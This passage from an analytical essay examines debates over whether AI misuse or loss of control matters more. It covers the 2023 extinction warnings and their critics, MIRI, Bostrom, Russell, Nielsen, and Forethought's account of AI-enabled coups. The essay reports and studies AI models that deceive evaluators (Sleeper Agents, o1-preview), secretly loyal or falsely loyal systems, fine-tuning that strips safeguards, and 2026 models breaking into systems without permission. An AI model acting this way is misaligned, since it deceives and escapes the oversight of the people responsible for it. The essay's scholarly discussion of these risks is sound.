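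Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment, called the essay's language on existential risk the strongest to appear in such an authoritative Chinese outlet. In *Trump on superintelligence*, jacquesthibs (2026) cautioned that some readers may take the essay as the journal's own view rather than a change of policy, and that it does not call for slowing AI down. Meanwhile, Chinese companies were talking openly about models that train themselves.

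Governments and laboratories therefore shifted their focus to misuse only partly. The shift went furthest in 2025, when two governments renamed their institutes and OpenAI moved most of the abilities that could lead to loss of control to its research list, but that same year DeepMind, the EU and California all wrote loss of control into their rules. By the end of 2026, loss of control was prominent again in Washington and Beijing, mainly because models had broken into real systems, although developers could still shut down and repair those models. The founding writers had ranked misuse second because they were worried about a machine that nobody could shut down. The official texts of late 2026 seldom mention such a machine, apart from the essay in *Qiushi*.

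## The extinction warnings of 2023 and the charge that they hide human actors

The founding writers' fear of an uncontrollable machine reached a mass audience in spring 2023. On 22 March, the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on dangers from powerful technologies, published the open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023). Its signatories, who eventually numbered more than 31,000, called on all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, and on governments to step in if the laboratories would not agree quickly. They asked whether people should risk "loss of control of our civilization".

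On 30 May 2023, the Center for AI Safety published a one-sentence statement. It begins "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" and groups the risk with pandemics and nuclear war. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) lists among the signatories Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the field's most eminent researchers, and Altman and Hassabis, who ran two of the leading AI companies. According to DW's *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'* (2023), the organisers kept the statement short because people found it difficult to voice concerns about the most severe risks.

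Critics objected that talk of AI escaping control treats the machine as the agent and leaves out the companies that build and sell it, the states that buy it and the people who use it. Twenty years earlier, Hibbard had accused the Singularity Institute of neglecting corporate and political power, but the later critics went further and asked who benefits from that neglect.

### A sentence with no company in it

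The charge can hold even if no one lied. An official who hears that AI might kill everyone would naturally ask how clever AI will become and what it will do, and would see an AI company's chief executive as an expert on a natural hazard. The same event could be described by saying that a few companies might build and sell a product that kills everyone. The official would then see the executive as a manufacturer, and would ask who allowed this, who is making money from it and who will pay for the damage.

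The founding writers' ranking of misuse below the control problem seems to obscure human actors further. If the builders' intentions hardly affect what a superintelligence does, there may seem little point in asking who the builders are.

The extinction statement is open to this criticism, since its 22 words mention no company, government or user. It compares AI to both pandemics and nuclear war, although a pandemic can start without anyone deciding to start it, while somebody has to order a nuclear attack. The criticism applies less to the pause letter, which accused the laboratories of an "out-of-control race", said that decisions about AI "must not be delegated to unelected tech leaders", and called for new regulators and for liability when AI causes harm.

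### The Stochastic Parrots reply

The first work the pause letter cites is a 2021 paper on the dangers of large language models by Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru, Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell, who did not welcome the citation. They called such a model a "stochastic parrot" because, in their view, it strings words together by probability without understanding what the words mean.

Within days, Gebru, Bender and colleagues (2023) published a reply through the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR), which Gebru had founded. *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots* argues that the harms of AI "follow from the acts of people and corporations deploying automated systems". It also argues that phrases such as "powerful digital minds" exaggerate what the systems can do and encourage people to see a sentient being behind the text. In their view, people then hold the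 system responsible when they should hold its builders responsible.

The harms they had in mind were already happening. *Ethicists fire back at 'AI Pause' letter* (2023), a press report on the reply, lists among them the exploitation of workers and the concentration of power in a few hands. They wanted regulators to enforce transparency and prevent exploitative labour practices. They also agreed with several of the letter's proposals, such as watermarks for synthetic media, but Fox Business' *Tech experts slam letter calling for AI pause that cited their research* (2023) quotes their complaint that "fearmongering and AI hype" overshadowed these proposals. Mitchell told Reuters, in *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research* (2023), that the letter's priorities benefited the institute's supporters. The Musk Foundation was a major donor to the institute.

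Most of these harms are neither misuse nor misalignment as the founding writers understood them. A company that pays people very little to label disturbing images does not set out to hurt them, and its model may do exactly what the company wants. The harm comes from ordinary business and falls on other people, which is closest to what Zwetsloot and Dafoe called structural risk. Gebru and colleagues were therefore rejecting the comparison between misuse and the control problem, which left out most of what companies do, rather than arguing that misuse should rank higher.

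Bender and the sociologist Alex Hanna pressed the point that summer in Scientific American's *AI Causes Real Harm. Let's Focus on That over the End-of-Humanity Hype* (2023). They called harms such as wrongful arrests and deepfake pornography the real threat of AI, rather than any imagined power to wipe out humanity. But a wrongful arrest is no evidence about whether a future system could escape control. Their dismissal of extinction risk depends on a low opinion of what AI can do, which has held up poorly since 2023. The argument about accountability doesn't depend on that opinion, because a company is answerable for its product whether or not the product understands language.

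### Chiang on corporations

The science fiction writer Ted Chiang had made a more psychological argument in 2017. Musk had been warning audiences about an AI that is told to pick strawberries and improves itself until it covers the world with strawberry fields. In *Silicon Valley Is Turning Into Its Own Worst Fear*, Chiang asked why technologists found this plausible. He thought a superintelligence could take almost any form, but when Silicon Valley tried to imagine one, it came up with "no-holds-barred capitalism".

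The strawberry picker pursues one goal and grows as fast as it can, without considering whether the goal is worth the damage. Chiang called this a lack of insight. He pointed out that machines without insight are already everywhere, and "we just call them corporations" (quoted in Salon, 2017). In his view, billionaires expect an AI to stop at nothing because they had behaved that way themselves.

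Scott Alexander replied in *Maybe The Real Superintelligent AI Is Extremely Smart Computers* (2018) that a resemblance between two things does not make one of them imaginary. Fusion power plants would resemble stars in many ways, but that doesn't mean they will never exist.

This answers Chiang if he meant to show that the danger isn't real. His explanation also fits Musk much better than it fits Turing, Good or Wiener, who worried about intelligent machines decades before Silicon Valley had any billionaires. But his comparison of AI to companies is useful even without the psychological explanation. Governments struggle to stop companies from pursuing profit at the public's expense, even though companies are made of people who have consciences and can go to prison. An AI with a badly chosen goal would lack even those restraints. If a company chooses that goal, controlling the AI and controlling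 the company may turn out to be the same problem.

### Gebru and Torres on the ideology behind the warnings

In *The TESCREAL Bundle* (2024), Gebru and Torres examined the people who issue these warnings. TESCREAL is an acronym for seven overlapping movements, from transhumanism to longtermism, the view that the effects of our actions on the far future matter most. Bostrom's calculation about 10<sup>16</sup> future lives is typical of longtermist reasoning.

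Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres argue that testers cannot check artificial general intelligence (AGI) against a specification, as they can a system built to read X-rays, because AGI has no defined task. They then ask why so many companies treat AGI as an unquestioned goal, and trace much of the motivation to a moral outlook with roots in Anglo-American eugenics. They argue that the movement to build AGI harms marginalised groups and centralises power while using the language of safety "to evade accountability". They urge researchers to work on defined tasks instead.

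The history of eugenics cannot show that a superintelligence would be controllable, because an idea's origins do not determine whether it is true. The paper makes a stronger case about the overlap between the people who warn about AGI and the people who build it. The young Yudkowsky was in a hurry to build a self-improving AI, and Altman signed the extinction statement seven years after co-founding OpenAI. An official who took advice only from this circle would have heard much more about how to build AGI safely than about whether to build it.

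But the circle also includes MIRI, and it is hard to see how its warning that a superintelligence would kill everyone helps AI companies evade accountability. Bostrom even shared the conclusion about testing, since he also thought that no test could show a superintelligence to be safe, though for a different reason.

### Normal technology and legal persons

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor object that both utopian and dystopian writers treat AI as "a separate species", though they make no accusation about anyone's motives. They compare AI with electricity and the internet, which changed the world without acquiring purposes of their own. They use the phrase "normal technology" to describe current AI, to predict its foreseeable future and to recommend how to treat it. In their view, AI is a tool that people can and should keep under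 control.

If AI is a tool, the important questions are who holds it and what rules they follow. Narayanan and Kapoor want governments to make society more resilient to a range of possible harms. They fear that drastic measures designed for an uncontrollable superintelligence would do damage if no such system appears. Licensing, for example, might confine powerful models to a few companies and so concentrate power in the way those companies' critics fear.

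The founding writers would agree that people should keep control, but they doubted that people can, and calling the technology normal does not settle whether they can. In 2026, models broke into other organisations' systems, which no electricity grid has done. People could still stop and correct the models, however, so the incidents do not refute Narayanan and Kapoor either. *AI is Not Normal Technology*, a critical response, grants that they may be nearly right about jobs in 2035 but argues that AI might change what it means to be human more than any earlier technology did.

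Pope Leo XIV addressed responsibility more directly in October 2026, in a speech to AI scientists at the Vatican. Catholic Culture's *Pope offers scientists 5 considerations in guiding AI’s development* (2026) lists "Machines are tools, not persons" as the second of the five. Leo warned that granting AI systems rights or legal personhood risks "obscuring human responsibility" and would leave injured people facing "a faceless entity". For instance, if the law treated a medical chatbot as a person, a patient harmed by its advice might have to sue the chatbot, which owns nothing, while its developer kept the profits.

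*Report from the Vatican* (Marcus, 2026) reproduces Leo's first consideration, that the future of AI "depends on the choices we make". This counters a different way of hiding human actors, which is to believe, as Altman did in 2015, that nobody can stop AI. Somebody who believes this can build AI without feeling responsible for its existence.

The speech did not attack people who fear losing control of AI. The Future of Life Institute, which had published the pause letter, helped to organise the meeting, and Russell took part. The two positions are compatible because the control problem does not require a machine to be a person. The chess program Stockfish, for example, chooses moves that lead towards a win even though it has no rights or inner life.

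### Coups with obedient machines

*AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a critique from within the AI safety field, accepts nearly everything the founding writers said about how powerful AI could become, but focuses on the danger posed by people. Published by Forethought, a research organisation that studies the consequences of advanced AI, it considers systems that surpass the best human experts at tasks such as weapons design, strategy and hacking. It treats the leaders of AI companies, heads of state and military officials as the most dangerous people.

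Even dictators now depend on soldiers, officials and workers, any of whom may refuse an order. Bostrom had treated this need for accomplices as a restraint on human takeovers. Forethought describes how AI could remove that restraint, beginning with an AI workforce loyal to one person. In one scenario, a government rushes to replace soldiers with robots during a crisis. The makers train the robots to obey both the law and the head of state but never specify which takes priority, so some robots would carry out an illegal order.

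A chief executive who had replaced most of the staff with obedient AI could also tell it to make the next generation of models secretly loyal to him or her. That generation would do the same to its successors, until a secretly loyal system was running military equipment that had passed every inspection. Alternatively, a few people might keep the most capable models to themselves. A coup may need only a small part of the armed forces, since past plotters have succeeded with a few battalions by stopping other units from intervening.

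Solving the control problem does not remove this danger, because engineers who can align an AI with the public good can also align it with one person. The danger may also remain if the problem goes unsolved, since a leader might stage a coup with systems that only pretend to be loyal, and hold power until those systems seize it. Yudkowsky would then be right that the AI rules in the end, but the coup would already have destroyed a democracy.

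Forethought's remedies are mostly about people. It recommends that developers audit models for secret loyalties and apply security rules to their own executives, and that governments buy military AI from several suppliers so that no one person can direct enough of it to stage a coup. It also recommends sharing advanced capabilities with several independent parties. Alexander's objection to OpenAI's founding plan applies here in a weaker form, since each additional party could be the careless one. Forethought partly allows for this and accepts a single centralised project where other risks make one necessary.

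DAIR would say that talk of superhuman AI helps hide the role of powerful people, but Forethought thinks superhuman AI is what would make those people so dangerous. A reader who dismissed all such talk as hype would have no reason to take the precautions against a coup.

### Did the warnings excuse the builders?

The early writers did blame developers. In 2004, Yudkowsky feared well-funded university researchers more than terrorists. Bostrom expected laboratories to neglect safety if they were racing each other. But the accusation was mainly of carelessness, and critics can fairly complain that the early writers said much less about greed, working conditions or the sale of surveillance software.

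The critics are less convincing if they take the ranking of misuse below the control problem to mean that builders do not matter. Yudkowsky claimed that builders' intentions do not affect what an uncontrolled superintelligence does. Their decision to build it still causes the catastrophe. If a kind person and a cruel one would both kill everybody by switching on the same machine, each is responsible for switching it on.

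Calling something dangerous also doesn't excuse the people who own it. Under English law, a tiger's keeper is liable for injuries it causes, even after taking every reasonable care, because a tiger is a dangerous animal. If anything, a company that says its product might escape control gives a court a reason to hold the company to a higher standard.

The 2023 campaign also included warnings about human attackers. The statement was too short to list any pathways to disaster, but Dan Hendrycks, the director of the Center for AI Safety, included the use of AI to make biological weapons among "numerous pathways." *Read This Terrifying One-Sentence Statement About AI’s Threat to Humanity* (Bova, 2023) reported his comments in a business magazine.

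In June 2023, a *Nature* editorial told people to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday". *Big bang, low bar* (2024) answers with a principle of risk management, that the worse a possible disaster is, the less likely it has to be before anyone can safely ignore it. This is a good reason to discuss extinction, but it doesn't determine how to discuss it, so a signatory could have followed the principle and still named the companies.

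### Experiments with headlines

Critics also claimed that extinction warnings distract people from the harm AI is already doing. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested this in three online experiments with 10,800 people. The first, in February 2024, had 3,000 American participants; the second, in May, had 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons; and the third, in June, had 4,800 Americans.

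Hoes and Gilardi, political scientists at the University of Zurich, divided participants into four groups. One group read five headlines and opening paragraphs about AI as a threat to humanity's existence, another read about immediate harms such as bias and misinformation, and a third read about benefits. The control group read none. ChatGPT had rewritten real news items in the style of the *New York Times* so that the style would be the same across topics. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely these were within ten years, and how significant they would be if they happened.

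The existential headlines raised people's ratings of AI's capability to cause existential catastrophe by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first study and 0.25 in the third. If they also distracted people from immediate harms, ratings of those harms should have fallen. The table shows how those ratings changed, and its last column gives the probability of a difference at least that large arising by chance, adjusted for the number of hypotheses.

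| Rating of immediate harms | Study | Scale | Effect of existential headlines | Adjusted P |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability | 1 | 1–5 | +0.18 | 0.00 |
| Capability | 3 | 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| Capability | 3 | 1–10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood | 2 | 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| Likelihood | 3 | 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact | 2 | 1–10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| Impact | 3 | 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

Six of the seven estimates are positive. The exception, from the second study, narrowly misses the usual 0.05 threshold, and a critic could reasonably have cited it if the research had ended there. But the larger third study did not reproduce it. Judging from the unadjusted P-value of 0.45, that study's result for impact is compatible with anything from a fall of about 0.2 points to a rise of about 0.4, so a large distraction effect is unlikely.

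Participants in the third study also considered immediate harms more likely than existential ones, whichever headlines they had read. They rated the two about equally for impact, which is surprising if existential harms include human extinction. Many people may not compare disasters as Bostrom did, or the ratings may have bunched near the top of the scale.

*From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) argues that warnings about extinction have not produced sustained public mobilisation. It bases this on earlier research and its own test of messages on 1,063 people. Concern rises more when a message is about jobs, relationships or mental health.

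### Blame, money and law

Hoes and Gilardi measured public concern shortly after people had read a few headlines. They did not test whom people hold responsible, which is the main issue in the charge that the warnings hide human actors. After reading about extinction, a person can worry just as much about biased software but be less inclined to blame the company that sold it. An experimenter could test this by showing one group a warning that AI may destroy humanity and another group the same warning with the developers as its grammatical subject, then asking both who should pay for the damage.

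Participants could also say they were worried about every risk at once, whereas legislatures have limited time and foundations have limited budgets. The second study included questions about support for AI policies, but Hoes and Gilardi do not report the answers in the main text. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a survey of research, accepts their result as evidence against distraction in individuals but treats the effects on institutional agendas, funding and regulatory attention as open questions.

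Later government action gives the distraction claim little support. President Biden's executive order came five months after the extinction statement and still began with present harms. Funding did not stop immediately either, since the Ford Foundation awarded DAIR $1.1 million in August 2023. These are single cases, and nobody knows what the order or the grant would have looked like without the two warnings.

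The critics' suspicion is hardest to dismiss on liability. The pause letter called for liability in 2023. Three and a half years later, the White House accord carried no penalties, and the fines under California's SB 53 were small for the companies it covers. Talk of extinction may have helped to produce such mild rules by making executives look like partners in preventing a disaster, but ordinary lobbying would explain the rules just as well.

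## How the founding writers answered the turn to misuse

While laboratories tested what a malicious user could do with a chatbot, the people who had ranked misuse second kept writing about it. Yudkowsky still ranked it second, although he changed his mind about what to do. Bostrom and Russell had both written at length about destructive people by 2019, before the tests began, and neither gave up on the control problem.

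### A careful project and the next one

In 2022, Yudkowsky published a long list of reasons to expect that advanced AI would kill everyone. By then he no longer asked for an AI that shared humanity's values. He wrote that he would accept one that carried out some decisive feat of engineering with less than a 50% chance of killing a billion people.

His list also dealt with competing projects. Chips are everywhere and researchers keep publishing better methods, so he supposed that two years after one organisation became able to destroy the world, five more would be able to. A leading organisation that saw the danger and stopped would gain only those two years, as would one that built a system too weak to be dangerous. A sponge is harmless too, he wrote, but owning one does not stop a rival laboratory from ending the world six months later.

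The careful project would therefore have to use its AI for what Yudkowsky called a pivotal act, an action big enough to stop anyone else from building a dangerous AI. His example, which he described as a mild exaggeration, was destroying all the world's GPUs, the chips that run most AI.

The rivals in this argument are careless, like the lone hacker in 2001, and the argument holds whether or not any of them is malicious. But other people would find a pivotal act hard to tell apart from misuse, because a small group would be using an obedient machine to force a decision on every government on Earth. Yudkowsky could reply that the alternative is extinction, but his remedy still required the kind of power that people who fear misuse want nobody to have.

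By 2025, MIRI was instead recommending that governments ban the development of superintelligence worldwide. *The Problem* supports the ban by repeating that cautious projects may halt without stopping incautious ones. MIRI wants governments to begin with an "off switch", which means identifying the companies involved, tracking the hardware and confining advanced work to a limited number of monitored sites. Yudkowsky had already written in *Time* in 2023 that states might have to be ready to bomb data centres.

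This reversed his position of 2001, when he told Joy that a ban would only hand AI to rogue states and fringe groups. He still thought that almost anyone might build a fatal AI if computing power became plentiful enough, but he no longer believed that a well-meaning project could build AI first and make it safe.

### "AI notkilleveryoneism"

As more people took up AI safety, the phrase came to cover more dangers, and some of the older writers wanted a new one. The half-joking replacement was "AI notkilleveryoneism", which the pseudonymous writer Tetraspace claims to have coined and Yudkowsky helped popularise. One contributor to *The goal of alignment is that the AI does not kill everyone*, an online discussion, liked it as a name for the work of reducing the risk that your own AI deliberately kills everybody. The same person thought the community had caused the confusion itself by using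 "alignment" loosely and slipping disputed claims into its definitions.

In *The risks of expanding the definition of 'AI safety'*, Albergotti (2024) reported that Yudkowsky wanted one name for keeping AI from killing everyone and another for making sure that banks' AI systems lend fairly, since "it is usually wiser to think about different problems differently". Yudkowsky also guessed that people who worked on bias were widening the term "AI safety" to stop efforts to prevent extinction, but he offered no evidence for that motive. Alondra Nelson, a former White House science official, disputed this history, telling Albergotti that early work on safe algorithms had always covered a broad range of harms and that the narrowing came later.

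Yudkowsky was addressing bias here, but his argument would also distinguish misuse from extinction risk, because a filter that stops a chatbot from explaining how to grow a virus would not stop a superintelligence with the wrong goal.

### Summoning a demon

MIRI restated the 2004 argument about al-Qaeda in machine learning terms. *The Problem* divides alignment into outer alignment, which means picking the right goal for an AI, and inner alignment, which means getting any particular goal into the AI at all. It compares the first to the folk tale about being careful what you wish for, and the second to a tale about a demon that need not obey the person who summoned it.

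MIRI considers inner alignment the more basic problem, and illustrates it with evolution. Natural selection "trained" human ancestors on one simple measure, the number of descendants they left. The people it produced don't want as many descendants as possible, but they do like sugar and fat, which were good signs of nourishing food until somebody invented junk food. Training an AI to score well on a measure may likewise give it goals that lead to high scores in training but not later.

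In MIRI's view, developers are nowhere near being able to "make wishes" with a superintelligence, so they are not on course for a catastrophe caused by a badly chosen wish.

That is a stronger claim than Yudkowsky's in 2004. His imaginary terrorists got some of what they asked for, because their machine filled the solar system with copies of the Qur'an. Under the 2025 argument, they would not get the books either. MIRI says that people who build such a machine do not have an artificial superintelligence (ASI), because "the ASI has you." The machine would pursue a goal that nobody had chosen, and someone who knew only the result could not tell whether a terrorist or a charity had built it.

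MIRI's research leaders put the chance of human extinction above 90 per cent unless governments intervene aggressively. That leaves very little probability that somebody will successfully misuse a superintelligence. Under the same estimate, a terrible attack with a weaker system could still happen first.

Current models usually do the small things ordinary users ask of them. MIRI responds that developers shape a model's outward behaviour by trial and error, without settling what it would pursue if it were far more capable. This may be right about superintelligence, but it gives no reason to doubt that today's models could help someone build a weapon, because a person who wants laboratory advice needs only the outward behaviour.

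### Why not campaign on bioterrorism?

In September 2025, Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, MIRI's president, published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book for the general public, along with a large website answering further questions. One answer, *Isn’t it smarter to rush ahead*, says that it doesn't matter whether good or bad people build superintelligence, because an AI's preferences "aren't sneezed onto it by whoever's standing closest".

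Another deals directly with the turn to misuse. Some people who feared superintelligence had been advising one another to talk about something more respectable, such as terrorists who get help from ChatGPT. Soares, in *Isn’t it smarter to avoid talking about extinction?*, gives four reasons against it:

- listeners notice when people argue for something they privately consider secondary
- politicians respond better to the real concern
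- measures against bioterrorism would not prevent superintelligence
- there may be too little time to lead people from familiar dangers to strange ones

Soares recalls dinners at which worried guests brought up AI-assisted terrorists, and an elected official replied that he was more afraid of self-improving AI that might wipe out humanity, and that somebody could build it within three years. Such anecdotes come from officials who had agreed to dine with these guests, so they are weak evidence about legislatures in general. The third reason is sounder, because screening orders for synthetic DNA would stop some attackers but would not affect a race to build superintelligence.

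Soares accepts that bioterrorism is a real issue and that some policies would help with both it and the danger of losing control of AI, but he objects to using the first as a stand-in for the second. By 2025 the founding writers were advising people not to say less than they believed. That advice conflicts with the suspicion that they had ranked misuse second only for tactical reasons, though it cannot establish anyone's motives in 2004.

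MIRI governance researchers Peter Barnett and Aaron Scher list misuse by rogue actors as one of four routes to catastrophe in their 2025 research agenda, alongside loss of control, war between great powers and authoritarian lock-in. All four are reasons for a halt. A government that can shut down dangerous computing clusters can do so whether it fears loss of control or misuse, so a supporter of the off switch has less need to decide which is worse.

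MIRI also did not deny that a controlled superintelligence would be a formidable weapon. Malo Bourgon of MIRI told the podcast Clearer Thinking in May 2026 that someone who had one would probably gain a decisive advantage over everyone else. This is consistent with *The Problem*, which denies only that anyone would "have" the superintelligence.

Lawfare's review judged that the book's thesis depends on three questions the book does not settle: how hard alignment is, whether a misaligned AI would succeed in overthrowing humanity, and what will happen before anyone builds the first superhuman system. The last question matters most for misuse. If very capable systems are in use for ten years before superintelligence arrives, malicious users will have that long to exploit them.

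### Bostrom's urn and Russell's weapons

Bostrom put destructive individuals at the centre of his 2019 paper *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis*. He compared inventing to drawing balls from an urn. Most balls so far have been white, meaning beneficial, or grey, meaning mixed. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. Humanity has not drawn one yet, perhaps only through luck.

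Bostrom's main example was "easy nukes", a scenario in which physicists discover that anyone can set off a nuclear explosion with glass, metal and a battery. Almost nobody would want to destroy a city, but in a population of billions a few people would, and Bostrom called them the apocalyptic residual. No treaty between governments could restrain them. He thought that a world with such a technology could survive only if the state could stop nearly every attempt in advance, and he described what this might take, including devices that everyone would wear to record what they did. He presented this surveillance as something that might be necessary, and was well aware that a tyrant could abuse it.

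This was less of a departure than it looks. In 2002 Bostrom had already ranked the deliberate misuse of nanotechnology as the most likely cause of sudden extinction, for much the same reason. The later paper extends the argument from nanotechnology to any invention that is cheap, destructive and hard to defend against. It does not claim that such an invention is more dangerous than a misaligned superintelligence.

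His writing since then has dealt more with what follows if control succeeds. *Deep Utopia* (2024) supposes that people have built superintelligence safely and governed it well, and asks what they would then live for. In a 2025 working paper, he proposed that companies developing AGI let people worldwide buy shares in them, so that more countries would have a stake in the result. He had told Ford in 2018 that people must solve the technical problem before they squabble over values. The 2025 proposal addresses that squabble, but it would do little about the apocalyptic residual, whom a financial stake would not deter.

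Russell always treated misuse as a serious problem. *Human Compatible* (2019) has a chapter on misuses of AI, including surveillance, automated persuasion and lethal autonomous weapons, before its chapter on overly intelligent machines. He argued that such weapons could become weapons of mass destruction because no one has to steer them, so a handful of people could launch as many as they could afford. By then he had been campaigning for a treaty against them for years.

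Russell proposed solving the control problem with a machine that is uncertain what people want and learns it from their behaviour. He saw that this raises the question of whose preferences the machine should serve. A machine that served only its owner would look for ways to benefit him at others' expense, including ways the law had failed to forbid, so Russell wanted machines to take everyone's preferences into account. Like Yudkowsky's Friendly AI, this safeguard protects the public only if the builder chooses to include it. Russell still feared losing control, and in July 2023 he told the US Senate, as MIRI quotes him, that AGI would bring potential catastrophic risks "up to and including human extinction".

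Other researchers combined the two worries as Russell did. *Isn't the real concern that people will misuse AI?*, an online FAQ, notes that several prominent people who work mainly on misalignment consider surveillance one of the most salient dangers of near-term AI. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, from Forethought, lists a takeover by whoever controls superintelligence as a separate challenge from a takeover by AI.

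### Does better control help the wrong people?

The physicist Michael Nielsen thinks much alignment research makes catastrophe more likely. *ASI existential risk* (Nielsen, 2025) begins with a doomsday cultist who asks a superintelligence to design a virus that spreads like measles, kills like Ebola and evades vaccines. The obvious reply is that the superintelligence's makers will train it to refuse.

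Nielsen answers that armies, open-source groups and people who dislike limits on knowledge will draw the line on dangerous knowledge in different places, or not draw it. They can also remove other people's safeguards cheaply. He cites a 2023 experiment in which the biologist Kevin Esvelt and colleagues spent only a few hundred dollars on further training that made an open model much more helpful about pandemic agents. Nielsen also sees a lasting imbalance between systems built to understand the world as deeply as possible and systems built to withhold dangerous truths. The first kind has a fixed target, while the second depends on a social agreement about which truths are dangerous, and people keep renegotiating it.

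In the 2010s, Paul Christiano developed reinforcement learning from human feedback, a way of training models on people's ratings of their answers. It made chatbots polite enough to sell, and ChatGPT's success brought enormous investment into the race for superintelligence. Nielsen expects later alignment methods to have the same effect, making powerful systems acceptable to customers and governments and so speeding up the discovery of a "recipe for ruin". He uses the term for a cheap and simple way of killing most of humanity, whereas Bostrom's black ball need not be cheap.

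Nielsen compares the danger of misuse to fire, which one person can start at no cost. In 2014, the United States lost about $55 billion to fire and spent another $273 billion on protection. Most of that protection is built into houses and streets, where nobody notices it, and no one has built an equivalent for engineered plagues.

He insists that he is not dismissing rogue machines and does not want people to build uncontrolled ones. He cares about how much destructive power exists, whoever or whatever wields it. He compares alignment researchers to a swimmer who needs stronger arms, trains nothing else and ends up with a weightlifter's body. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung reach a milder conclusion from a similar starting point. They still regard misalignment as a catastrophic risk, and recommend countering misuse with more robust models, methods for containing AI systems and, especially,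 good governance.

Nielsen's account of ChatGPT is good history but weaker as proof, because companies with so much to gain would probably have found another way to make chatbots presentable, perhaps a year or two later. His case is best read as advice to the next researcher. Companies will pay for alignment work that helps sell products, so he thinks a person who wants to reduce the danger should do something the market won't pay for, such as designing institutions.

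Readers on the forum LessWrong raised several objections in the comments on *ASI existential risk*. One suggested aligning AI to a principle of not developing technologies that human institutions cannot keep up with. That would restrain only the machines whose makers adopted it, the same complaint Nielsen had made about refusals. Another argued that governance and defensive technology offer only temporary protection, and that lasting protection would require an aligned superintelligence. The same reader conceded that such a machine would have to dissolve existing governments, which would resist. A third agreed that control is not fundamental to whether superintelligence is dangerous, but thought it fundamental to what people should do. In this reader's view, people should coordinate development if control is possible and perhaps stop if it is not.

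One commenter noted that Nielsen had ended up close to MIRI, which had also given up on alignment as the solution. The founders' writings contain an answer to Nielsen, but it has changed over time. In 2001, Yudkowsky's answer was a Sysop that would block every recipe for ruin by policing all the matter in the Solar System. In 2022, the answer was a single pivotal act to stop rival projects. Both depend on one controlled machine overpowering everyone else, and Nielsen regards such dominance as totalitarian. MIRI now argues that training on human ratings shapes only a model's outward behaviour, and so does not solve the control problem. If Nielsen and MIRI are both right, these training methods give malicious users better tools without reducing the risk of extinction.

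In *Alignment to Evil* (2026), Tetraspace considers a case in which somebody does solve the control problem. Governments agree to a halt and use the time to set up a careful project, which an authoritarian ruler then takes over. Such rulers tend to punish people for bringing bad news, which makes it harder to do engineering that must be very exact. Stalin promoted Trofim Lysenko, whose false theories damaged Soviet farming, but he also employed competent nuclear physicists, who built him an atomic bomb.

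Well-meaning experts might even help the ruler take control of the world, because if they refuse, he will hire incompetent people who may kill everyone. As Tetraspace understands MIRI's position, demanding "no authoritarians" now would shrink the coalition for a halt, which needs the Chinese Communist Party, and people can fight over the rest once they have survived. This applies Bostrom's 2014 order of work to diplomacy, and it has the same gap, because whoever runs the halt will be well placed to decide what comes after it.

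### Evidence from models that misbehave

Both sides can find support in the behaviour of existing models. MIRI cites Anthropic's "Sleeper Agents" paper of January 2024, in which researchers gave a model secret instructions during training. The model kept them secret under evaluation and tried, incompetently, to work out when lying to its evaluators would improve its chance of release. Apollo Research found similar behaviour in OpenAI's o1-preview, released that September. MIRI thinks some observers dismiss the behaviour too early because these first attempts are clumsy.

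Someone more worried about misuse can point out that people put the secret instructions there. A malicious builder could hide a purpose in a model the same way, which is the danger Forethought describes in its account of coups.

In 2026, models being tested entered other organisations' systems without permission. This fits another of MIRI's predictions, that a system pursuing an objective will treat whatever is in its way as an obstacle. The break-ins do not show that those models had lasting goals of their own, since a model that has learned to complete exercises may keep going without any further purpose. By Nielsen's argument, training that stops models from breaking rules on their own initiative would also make them more reliable tools for criminals, unless they refuse to help.

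MIRI would not be reassured about superintelligence even if later models behaved perfectly in tests. It compares such tests to judging whether someone would abuse great power by giving them power in a board game while they know you are watching. A model with no real chance to take over the world cannot show that it would turn one down. The objection is reasonable, but it makes MIRI's position very hard to test, because MIRI can treat bad behaviour as a warning without accepting good behaviour as evidence of safety. Danaher had made the same complaint about Bostrom's treacherous turn.
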